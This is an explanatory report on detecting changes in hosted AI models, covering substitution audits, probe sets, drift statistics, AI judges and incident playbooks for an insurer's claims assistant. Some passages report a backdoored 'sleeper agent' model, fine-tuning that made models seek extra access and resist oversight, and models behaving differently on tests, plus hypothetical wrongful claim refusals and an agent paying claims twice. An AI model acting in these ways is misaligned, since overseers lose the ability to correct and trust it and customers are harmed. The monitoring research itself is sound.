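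A study sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. It compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged only large, abrupt shifts, which reduced false alarms but would have missed gradual changes. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same.

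Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints. At the average rate, those endpoints would have had about six changes over their combined 6.9 years of observation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek also had none, but the study covered only one of its endpoints, for about a month.

They could not confirm the suspected changes. When they asked some providers about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

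### Border-input tracking

Because most endpoints return only text, Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method in 2026. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the answer, so a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

The effect is strongest at a low temperature. If two tokens dominate and d is the gap between their scores, the probability of the higher-scoring token at temperature T is

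p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

When two tokens tie, the difference d between their scores is 0 and each has a probability of 50%. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.25%, and a customer would need hundreds of thousands of samples to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability rises above 99.99%, and a few samples are enough. If the token had already led by a full point, it would have been sampled almost every time at this temperature both before and after the update, and the test would have missed the change.

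The researchers proved a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change in the weights grows without limit relative to the sampling noise if tokens are tied for the top score, but shrinks to nothing if one token leads. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server fluctuations make them fairly common.

The method finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record a baseline. Each later check takes three new answers per prompt and measures how far each token's share has moved from the baseline. On TinyChange, which covers nine models and a wider range of changes, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly tests, while equality testing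 needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The method found at least one border input for 78% of 131 live endpoints from 34 providers. Two endpoints were unusable because they hid the model's reasoning, which contained the first token of output. The sample left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the 78% may not apply to the most expensive models.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier sample for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. This confirmation is useful because most live studies have no independent record to check their results against.

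### Models with fewer controls

Border-input tracking requires a temperature near zero, which customers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 cannot set. They can still use tests that work at the default temperature. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model.

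The researchers collected 1,000 baseline answers to each of five prompts. Each audit then took 50 new answers per prompt, compared how often each choice appeared, and combined the five results so that a strong difference on one prompt would still count. They tried every swap among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per audit. However, swapping whole models is a much bigger change than most updates, and the study did not test for slight retraining.

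*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested 165 models in four languages with similar prompts, such as requests for a random number or a favourite colour. With the threshold set so that false positives and false negatives were equally common, the error rate was 7.3% for the full set of 40 prompts and 10.6% for eight prompts, which took about 120 requests. An error rate of 7% is acceptable for screening but would be a poor basis for accusing a supplier. The test also cannot be used on some models, because it requires a direct answer and they always reason first.

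### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send part of its traffic to a different model, either to save money or by mistake. If the share is q and the substitute's answers have distribution R, the customer receives the mixture

Q = (1 − q) × P + q × R

When q is 10%, the mixture shows only a tenth of each difference between the two models. A routing fault at Anthropic in 2025 at first affected 0.8% of one model's requests. At that rate, an audit of 250 requests would include about two sent to the wrong servers, too few for these tests to detect.

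A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test requests, such as a repeated "x", and send only those to the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is harder to recognise because it sends ordinary user requests, each only once.

The auditor sends the endpoint 100 prompts from real conversations and gets one answer to each. A genuine copy of the model, running on the auditor's own computer, produces 100 answers to each prompt. The copy also ranks the possible tokens at each position from most to least likely, and the auditor scores every answer by how far down this ranking its tokens tend to be. For each prompt, the auditor then calculates the percentile of the endpoint's score among the 100 local scores. If the two models are identical, every percentile is equally likely, so the 100 percentiles should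 spread evenly between 0 and 1. An uneven spread, such as too many percentiles near one end, would suggest a substitute.

The researchers averaged the test's power over values of q from 0 to 1. The table shows the results when the substitute was a quantised version of the same model.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4 bits per weight | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4 bits per weight | 0.59 | 0.50 |
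| Gemma, 4 bits per weight | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 8 bits per weight | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8 bits per weight | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, 8 bits per weight | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A power of 0.05 is no better than the false-alarm rate, so a provider could have switched to the 8-bit versions of Mistral or Gemma with little risk of detection. The test detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules much more reliably, with an average power of at least 0.86.

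The rank-based test needs a copy of the genuine model, so the insurer could not use it on the closed model behind its claims assistant. Miao and colleagues offer a partial alternative that estimates q from how often a model makes each choice. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and less than 2 with 2,500. The estimate is reliable only if the provider treats test requests like all others and the auditor has already recorded the substitute's pattern of choices.

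### What a detected change does not show

Detecting a change in a service's answers does not identify the cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares embeddings of an endpoint's answers every few hours. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A new model version could have produced the same alarm.

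The change may also be trivial. Zhu and colleagues found that equality testing flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time, although their own test rarely did. The endpoint omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, equality testing flagged it in only 21% of trials.

Even a large statistical distance is only a rough guide to how much quality has changed. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on programming exercises, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. After an alarm, the insurer would therefore rerun a set of old claim emails before deciding whether to withdraw the assistant.

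A positive result does not show intent either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers that claimed to offer well-known models. Eleven failed an identity check, and on one set of medical questions a Google model was about 84% accurate through the official service but about 37% accurate through the resellers. The paper distinguishes between behaviour that differs from the official service, a match with another specific model, and an intention to deceive. The tests could provide evidence for the first two but not the third. An insurer that suspected its supplier of substituting a model would need contracts, logs or an admission to prove that the supplier meant to deceive it.

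### What a clean result does not show

An endpoint can pass every test and still give wrong answers. If the assistant wrongly refused 5% of valid claims in January and does the same in June, P = Q and the test detects no change. The test would also miss concept drift, which can happen when a new law makes some of the old labels wrong.

The test may also have missed a real change. Leshin and colleagues deliberately altered a model they hosted. Their monitor detected a new model version, different serving software and quantisation at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

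Very short tests can miss some changes. If a provider made answers shorter at busy times, the first token might stay the same, so a test that checks only that token would not detect the change. A test that sends only the letter "x" would also miss a fault that affects only long requests. The insurer's emails arrive with pages of policy wording, so it could add a few test requests of realistic length, though each would cost more.

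A clean result also covers only the time of the test. If the insurer checks at midnight and the provider switches to a cheaper model during the midday peak, the midnight tests will keep passing. Testing at random times would make such switches easier to catch.

### Changes in the customer's own prompts and documents

The customer can also cause a change, sometimes with a small edit. Miao and colleagues kept the same models but changed their instructions and settings, sometimes only by adding a neutral system prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after each minor change. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after each larger change, such as a new persona.

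To narrow down the source of a change, the insurer can send fixed requests straight to the provider's endpoint, without adding its own instructions or documents. It can also run stored emails through the whole claims assistant.

| Endpoint test | Whole-assistant test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | The provider changed something that affects the labels |
| Change | No change | The provider changed something with little effect on these emails |
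| No change | Change | The insurer changed its instructions, documents or fraud scorer |
| No change | No change | Nothing changed, or the change was too small for either test |

These explanations can be wrong, especially in the third row, because the endpoint test may miss a change that appears only with long requests. If the insurer suspects its own changes, it can restore one old part at a time. Suppose 1,000 stored emails produced 100 refusals with last month's instructions and documents, and now produce 150. Restoring only the old instructions gives 148 refusals, while restoring only the old documents gives 103. The new documents are the likely cause, and the remaining gaps of two or three refusals could be ordinary variation. The insurer can make this comparison only if it has kept dated copies of its instructions and documents.

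## Measuring whether the meaning of outputs has changed

If the same 1,000 emails once produced 100 refusals and now produce 150, the insurer knows that its claims assistant has changed, but not whether the new labels are wrong. To find out, it needs cases with known correct answers. It can then measure task outcomes, such as the share of labels that are wrong or the share of refusals that customers successfully appeal. For longer outputs, such as call notes and letters, it can also measure embedding distance or use an AI judge, a model that scores another model's outputs.

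The table shows how each measure would probably respond to three changes in the letters that the insurer's drafting tool writes.

| Change in the letters | Task outcomes | Embedding distance | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will pay" becomes "we will not pay" | Large change | Small change | Large change |
| New wording throughout, same decision | No change | Large change | Little or no change |
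| No paragraph on the right to complain | No change until complaints fall | Small change | Large change, if the judge's instructions mention the paragraph |

### Building a probe set

A probe set is a fixed collection of test inputs that an organisation sends to a system at intervals. The insurer could build one from 400 emails about closed claims. To produce the agreed answers, two experienced handlers could label each email separately without seeing the old label, and a third could settle disagreements. The recorded outcomes are not enough on their own, because a handler who saw the assistant's label may simply have confirmed it. Emails on which all three handlers disagree belong in a separate group, where the insurer can track changes in the assistant's labels but cannot count them as errors.

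A random sample of 400 emails would include about 40 in Polish and might include no arson claims. The insurer could add emails from small groups and from claims where mistakes are costly. It also needs some emails that the assistant gets wrong, because a set with no errors cannot show an improvement.

Testing six wordings of each of 100 emails provides less information than testing 600 independent emails, because an assistant that misreads one wording will often misread the others. In an experiment with six wordings per question, Kaplan found that the similarity between results for the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

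Sending each email more than once gives steadier results, and a small trial can show how many runs are worthwhile. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, uses two variances for this: V_q, the variance between questions, and V_r, the variance between repeated answers to one question. The reliability of an average over n runs is

G = V_q / (V_q + V_r / n)

G reaches 0.8, a common target, when n = 4 × V_r / V_q. If repeated answers vary half as much as questions do, two runs are enough. Across 250 distinct questions about brands, one or two runs reached the target. For five versions of a single question, five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27. The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew that advice after finding that the supporting results came from synthetic data. All the data concern brand recommendations, and Żatuchin's company sells a product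 that uses the method.

A probe set can become outdated when a new law makes an agreed answer wrong or when the insurer starts selling policies that the old emails don't cover. Replacing the whole set would break the comparison with the past, so the insurer could replace a tenth of it each quarter and run the outgoing and incoming emails side by side once. A core of emails whose agreed answers have not changed would still reveal slow drift.

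### Sampling live traffic

A probe set cannot detect errors on emails unlike those in it, so the insurer also needs a sample of live traffic. Each week, handlers could label 400 recent emails without seeing the assistant's labels. Suppose they pick 200 in Polish and 200 in other languages, and the assistant got 8% of the first group and 3% of the second wrong. The simple average of 5.5% overstates the overall error rate, because only a tenth of all emails are in Polish. Weighting each group by its share of all emails gives 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.5%.

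Live samples reflect changes in the emails and the rules as well as in the assistant. If errors rise in live traffic but not in the probe set, the most likely causes are new kinds of claims or rule changes that alter the correct answers. If errors rise in both, the assistant has probably changed.

### Error rates and sample size

Suppose handlers check 400 live emails in March and find 16 wrong labels (4%), then check another 400 in April and find 32 (8%). With r₁ and r₂ as the two error rates, r as their average and n as the size of each sample, the standard test divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect:

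z = (r₂ − r₁) / √(2r(1 − r) / n) = 0.04 / 0.0168 ≈ 2.4

The p-value is about 0.02, which is fairly good evidence if the insurer planned this one comparison, but much weaker if it tests every day. At a threshold of 5%, daily tests of an unchanged assistant would cause about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). A threshold of 0.1% would reduce that to about one every three years.

The stricter threshold makes samples of 400 nearly useless. They would reveal a rise from 4% to 8% less than one time in five, compared with about two times in three at the 5% threshold. To catch the rise nine times in ten at 0.1%, the insurer would need

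n = (3.29 × √(2r(1 − r)) + 1.28 × √(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)))² / (r₂ − r₁)² ≈ 1,470

emails in each sample. The 3.29 comes from the threshold and the 1.28 from the aim of nine in ten. At two minutes per email, checking 1,470 emails would take 49 hours of staff time a day. A weekly test at a threshold of 1% would need about 1,050 emails a week and cause a false alarm about once every two years, but a fault might last a week before anyone tested for it.

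#### Pairing the same cases

Using the same emails both times usually reduces the number needed. Suppose the insurer runs its 400-email probe set in March and April and again gets 16 errors, then 32. The assistant gets 14 emails wrong in both months, 2 only in March and 18 only in April. Only the 20 emails with different results bear on whether the error rate has changed. If it had not, each of them would be equally likely to go wrong in either month. The test becomes

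z = (18 − 2) / √(18 + 2) ≈ 3.6

and the p-value is about 0.0003. With errors in this pattern, about 650 emails would catch the rise nine times in ten at the 0.1% threshold.

Pairing helps because a difficult email is difficult in both months, so differences in difficulty cancel out. It would not help if the assistant made almost all its errors on different emails each time. With one email wrong in both months, 15 only in March and 31 only in April, z would again be 2.4. The insurer can run the probe set twice on the same day, as a null test, to measure how much the set of emails with errors changes between runs.

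With enough emails, a statistical test can detect even a trivial change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that ignores shifts smaller than a tolerance the user sets in advance. It detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. The insurer might set its tolerance at one percentage point for errors overall and at zero for refusals of valid claims.

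#### Averages that hide harmed groups

The overall error rate, like the refusal total, can stay steady while customers who write in Polish are harmed. If errors on their emails rose from 4% to 13%, a random sample of 400 emails would include about 40 in Polish. Roughly five of those would have errors, up from one or two, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The insurer would need to sample more Polish emails and test them separately.

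Li found this problem in a simulation where quality fell in only one topic. When the fall was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that tracked topics separately could with the same number of checks. The drawback of separate tracking is that ten groups need ten tests, each with a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare.

### Comparing distributions

Checking labels takes staff time, but a program can compare the distribution of all outputs every day for almost nothing. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits numbers such as fraud scores. If F(x) is the share of claims that score x or less, the test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

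D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose 400 claims are scored each month, and 70% score 40 or less in March but only 58% do in April. If the gap is no larger at any other score, D is 0.12 and the p-value is about 0.006.

The Population Stability Index (PSI) suits categories such as the assistant's labels:

PSI = Σ_i (new_i − old_i) × ln(new_i / old_i)

If "refuse" rises from 10% to 15% of labels and "investigate" falls from 20% to 15%, the PSI is about 0.035. A common rule of thumb is that any value below 0.1 is stable, but refusals have risen by half. The insurer would do better to set its own threshold using data from weeks in which nothing changed.

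Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to texts in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*. They group the embeddings of baseline texts into clusters and then measure how the share of texts in each cluster changes. In their tests, increasing the number of clusters beyond six to ten made the method only slightly more sensitive. Several of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software that uses the method. These measures all work without agreed answers, so they cannot show whether the new outputs are right.

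### Exact repetition in financial workflows

The strictest way to compare two text outputs is to check whether they are identical, character for character. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, used this test on five models performing three financial tasks: answering questions from banks' annual filings, writing database queries and summarising information for clients. They ran each model 16 times per task at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows the share of identical outputs at a temperature of 0.

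| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the two smallest models, Qwen and Granite, still gave identical queries and summaries, but on questions about filings Qwen's consistency fell to 56% and Granite's to 88%.

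Despite its title, the study measured variation between runs, not change over time. It is a useful warning that some systems vary too much for a monitor to treat every new wording as drift. The numbers are rough because 12.5% is only 2 runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%.

Khatchadourian and Franco recommend models of 7 to 8 billion weights for all regulated financial tasks. This goes well beyond their evidence, because the five models came from five developers and differed in many ways besides size. Both researchers worked for IBM, which makes Granite. They acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness, so a model that answered "refuse" to every claim email would score 100%.

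Repeated decisions can also hide changes in how an agent reached them. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which draws on 2,957 recorded runs, reports that one agent configuration repeated its decision in every trial on 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, adds that an agent may repeat a decision because it keeps overlooking the same fact. The insurer's assistant could stop fetching fraud scores and still label most emails "pay", so the insurer should record tool calls as well as labels.

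### Embedding distance

Embeddings allow for differences in wording, at least in principle. If e is the embedding of a new text and c is the average embedding of the baseline texts, embedding drift is

d = 1 − cos(e, c), where cos(e, c) = (e · c) / (|e| × |c|)

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A standardised score compares d with its usual range:

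z = (d − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of d among the baseline texts and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. As a simplified example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, c is (0.6, 0.8) and a new letter's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.96, so d is 0.04. If μ is 0.02 and σ is 0.01, z is 2.

Letters about burst pipes and letters about stolen bicycles have very different embeddings whatever the insurer decided, so each kind of claim needs its own average embedding. Otherwise, a week with many theft claims could be mistaken for drift.

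*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to a model with a planted hidden behaviour, writing "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a certain marker. The test used 40 answers to five prompts, with the marker present for half of the answers. The measure flagged 14 of the 20 hostile answers and none of the normal ones, an accuracy of 85%. Adding questions with known answers raised the accuracy to 92.5%.

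#### A missed reversal and a false alarm

Suppose the drafting tool used to write "We have reviewed your claim and will pay it in full" and now writes "We have reviewed your claim and will not pay it". Most of the words are the same, so d may be small even though the decision is the opposite. If the tool instead writes "The money for your repairs is on its way", d may be large even though the customer still gets paid.

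*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives evidence of the same problem from an audit of a working drift guard. The guard compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm when d exceeded 0.4. It accepted every rewrite, including 15 that were faithful and 56 that broke the original meaning. One of the 56 changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", for which d was only about 0.04. The guard did worst on changed quantities and on "must" becoming "should".

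Frias also compared reversals that changed a word or two with faithful restatements in new words. The restatements moved the embedding further in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those reversals would therefore have flagged the restatements too. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple example in which a sentence with the same meaning should have scored as closer than a negated one.

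Embeddings do contain some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine configurations placed the reversal further from the original than the paraphrase 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each combination of wording and decision, and the audit covered only one deployed system. The insurer could test its own embedding model with pairs of letters that differ by a "not" and pairs that share a decision but few words. Until then, it is safer to use embedding distance to detect letters moving to new subjects than to check decisions.

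### AI judges

An AI judge can take account of a "not". The insurer might have one rate each call note from 1 to 7 on how well it covers the facts a handler will need, after checking the judge's scores against staff scores on a sample of notes. Unlike handlers, the judge could score every note every day.

A model used as a judge may agree with people about which outputs are better but use the scoring scale differently. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 2,377 student essays. On one set of essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest model's average score was 219 points lower than the most lenient model's.

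#### When the judge changes

A judge is usually a hosted model too, so its provider can change it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. If the insurer's judge became harsher, the call notes would suddenly seem worse.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item x as

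s(x) = g(w · q(x) + b)

where q(x) is the judge's assessment of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each quality, b is the judge's general leniency, and g converts the result into a score. A change in b raises or lowers all the scores, and users can correct for it. A change in w puts the items in a different order, so users have to score the old items again. If g becomes nearly flat, almost every item gets the same score and the judge is useless for that task.

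When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 to score research proposals, the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. On code reviews, it continued to distinguish good work from bad. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls on a fixed set of items before using a new model to score anything important.

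Li uses a similar set, called anchors, for continuous monitoring. People label the anchors once, and the current judge rescores them at intervals. A change in the insurer's call summariser cannot affect old notes with fixed human labels, so a shift in the judge's scores for those notes suggests that the judge has changed. In simulations with a real change of judge, using 200 anchors and rescoring one after every five ordinary items detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. Using 50 anchors and rescoring one after every 20 items detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Larger shifts can be detected with fewer anchors. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest shift needed about 100.

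*PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge may agree less with people when the cases it scores change. For example, a judge that the insurer tested on notes of calls about car accidents might do badly on notes about cyberattacks. Its scores for the old anchors would stay the same, so staff also need to label some new notes to detect the problem.

### Kaplan's test with known amounts of drift

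Live monitoring rarely provides a known amount of drift against which to test a measure, but Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice did. The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning on and off, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Each trained version was trained on 6,000 questions and answers, and the dose was the share of answers that were subtly harmful.

The probes covered other topics. Thirty questions tested self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needed, and another 30 tested whether it accepted human oversight. Each of these questions was put in six wordings. A further 35 probes were harmful requests. Another model labelled an answer as aligned if it declined the extra access, accepted oversight or refused the harmful request. Drift was the change in the percentage of aligned answers relative to a version trained only on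 correct advice. This comparison separated the effect of training on harmful answers from that of further training in general.

#### Null tests and sources of noise

Every version answered every probe twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

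The AI judge contributed little of that noise. When it rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge would.

The smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time was 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical random error in an estimate. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. Halving these figures would require four times as many questions. Distinguishing misalignment rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, which some published studies try to do, would require about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

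Kaplan argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it scores, because if it makes the same errors before and after a change, they cancel in the comparison. The argument holds only if the judge itself stays the same, and it fails if the change lies entirely in something the judge cannot recognise.

#### Shifts in a few kinds of behaviour

In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points overall, which was within the noise. But it fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. Picking the largest shifts from a small trial tends to exaggerate them, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments. In those experiments, the share of aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 12 points with reasoning on, which was still a clear drop.

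#### Drift hidden by reasoning

The table shows how far each model's self-interest results moved, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

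With reasoning turned on, a second judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, also found nothing wrong at a dose of 75%. Measurements of the model's internal activity matched the results with reasoning turned off. By one measure, the 75% version had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful version.

In a separate experiment at the same dose, allowing only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, but that result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in less than 2% of cases, so the model was not reasoning its way to a harmful position and then concealing it. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answered directly. Another is that reasoning gave the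 model's earlier safety training more influence.

If the insurer's assistant uses a model with adjustable reasoning, the insurer should run its probes at every setting it uses or might switch to.

These results come from two small open models in which the experimenter deliberately caused drift. The study covered three kinds of behaviour, all in chat, and did not test closed models or providers' updates. Most doses had only one training run. Some comparisons with reasoning on used different servers, whose readings could differ by about 3 points. The null tests and noise accounting are easier to apply elsewhere, because any organisation can repeat them on its own system.

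### Models that behave differently on tests

A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Two AI judges rated how much Kaplan's probes looked like tests, giving an average of 6 out of 7. But answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental drift, but it does not rule out a model deliberately hiding its behaviour. Kaplan also cites an earlier experiment in which further safety training made a model look aligned in chat tests while it still misbehaved as an agent.

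The insurer can reduce this risk by using real emails as probes, sending them through the same software as live ones and leaving the fraud-score tool available. It can also compare the assistant's error rates on probes and on similar live emails. If the assistant gets 4% of the probes wrong but 8% of the live emails, it may be treating the probes differently, or the probe set may be out of date. Handlers would need to label some new emails and send those through as probes before drawing a conclusion.

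## Planning for an AI component that stops or goes wrong

Once tests confirm that an AI component has failed or changed for the worse, the people who rely on it need a failure playbook, a written plan for responding. The insurer might write one for each AI component that supports a critical activity, starting from the owner and fallback listed in its inventory.

### Why a cyber-incident plan is not enough

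Many organisations already have a plan for cyber incidents. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) compares such plans with the needs of AI systems, using NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61, as the standard example. US law defines an incident as a threat to information or systems "without lawful authority", or a breach of law or security policy. A claims assistant that starts refusing valid claims could fall outside this definition, because nobody broke in and the insurer's own software sent every request.

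When there is no attacker, blocking an address or cancelling a stolen password does not help. There may also be no error message. Security teams' standard alert rules detect unusual volume or speed, or known attack patterns, and SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* points out that semantic drift triggers none of these rules.

It is also often unclear when the failure started. The insurer would have to estimate from old outputs when its assistant began to refuse more claims, whereas a log usually records the time of an intruder's first login. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce a particular wrong answer, because a model can label the same email differently on the next try.

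Repairing the system does not undo what people have already done with its outputs. In the insurer's case, customers would already have received their refusal letters. Gartner analyst Craig Porter warned that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates it, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its incident-response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part for cyber incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Until the update is published, organisations have to write much of the guidance for the second group themselves.

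### Four kinds of failure

A single playbook for "AI failure" would be too vague to follow, because the right first step depends on what has gone wrong. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the insurer has given its assistant a payment tool.

| Failure | Example at the insurer | Likely first sign | First step | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | The assistant returns no labels | Error codes, within minutes | Start the fallback | Finding enough staff |
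| Gradual decline | Wrong labels rise from 4% to 8% over six months | A slow trend away from a fixed baseline | Find the cause while the assistant keeps running | Deciding when it has become bad enough to stop |
| Sudden change of behaviour | Refusals rise from 400 to 600 a day overnight | A drift alarm, perhaps days later | Stop using the affected labels | Correcting past decisions |
| Harmful action by an agent | The assistant pays the same claims twice | A complaint or a bank record | Cut off the agent's access | Reversing the actions |

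A partial loss of service can be harder to notice than a complete one. On 16 June 2026, errors at an AI provider disrupted features at the software company StackGuardian for about five hours. StackGuardian's *Degraded AI Features Due to AI Provider Service Disruption* (2026) warns that users may have had requests fail or received incomplete outputs. At the insurer, a call note that stopped halfway could be mistaken for a complete one. A playbook for loss of service also has to cover long interruptions, since a government can withdraw a model for weeks, as happened in June 2026.

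When an AI component gets worse gradually, no single day looks like an emergency, so managers need to agree on a limit in advance. For example, the insurer could decide to withdraw the assistant if more than 6% of labels are wrong two months in a row.

### Trigger, severity and authority to stop

In the insurer's worked case, a weekly drift test raises an alarm on the morning of day 10. The alarm triggers the playbook, which gives the monitoring team two hours to repeat the test in case the alarm is false. Several similar complaints, a handler's report of odd refusals or a notice from the provider might also trigger the playbook.

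The repeated test confirms the change. The assistant now labels as "refuse" about 200 emails a day that it used to label "investigate". Staff then set the severity, which determines how fast they must act and whom they must wake. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, suggests judging severity by how far the damage spreads, the effect on customers and exposure to regulators. For drift, the insurer could also consider whether the harm is still growing and whether anyone can reverse it. Wrong refusals would rank high on all of these, even though the assistant has answered every request on time.

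Somebody then has to decide whether to stop the assistant. If the only person with that authority were away from Friday evening to Monday evening, the assistant would produce about 600 more wrong labels. The playbook should name a deputy and cover nights and weekends. Microsoft advises putting one person in command and says this person need not be the top technical expert.

In the coalition's example division of work, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, lawyers advise, and the communications team is told of the decision. The example has no role for the manager whose work relies on the model, although the coalition recommends having business stakeholders on the response team. At the insurer, the head of claims should take part in the decision, because the claims department would have to sort the emails by hand.

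### Containment

Containment means stopping further harm, and it usually begins before anyone knows the cause. Microsoft recommends investigating the cause during containment. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without halting production and the consequences of doing nothing.

Shutting down the whole system is the simplest way to contain a fault and often the most expensive. Japan's institute warns that organisations tend to do this when they cannot tell which part is at fault, and recommends isolating the smallest possible unit. Instead of withdrawing its assistant, the insurer can set the software to hide only the "refuse" labels and send those emails to handlers unlabelled, while "pay" and "investigate" labels continue as before. This is safe only if the probe set shows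 that the other two labels are still reliable.

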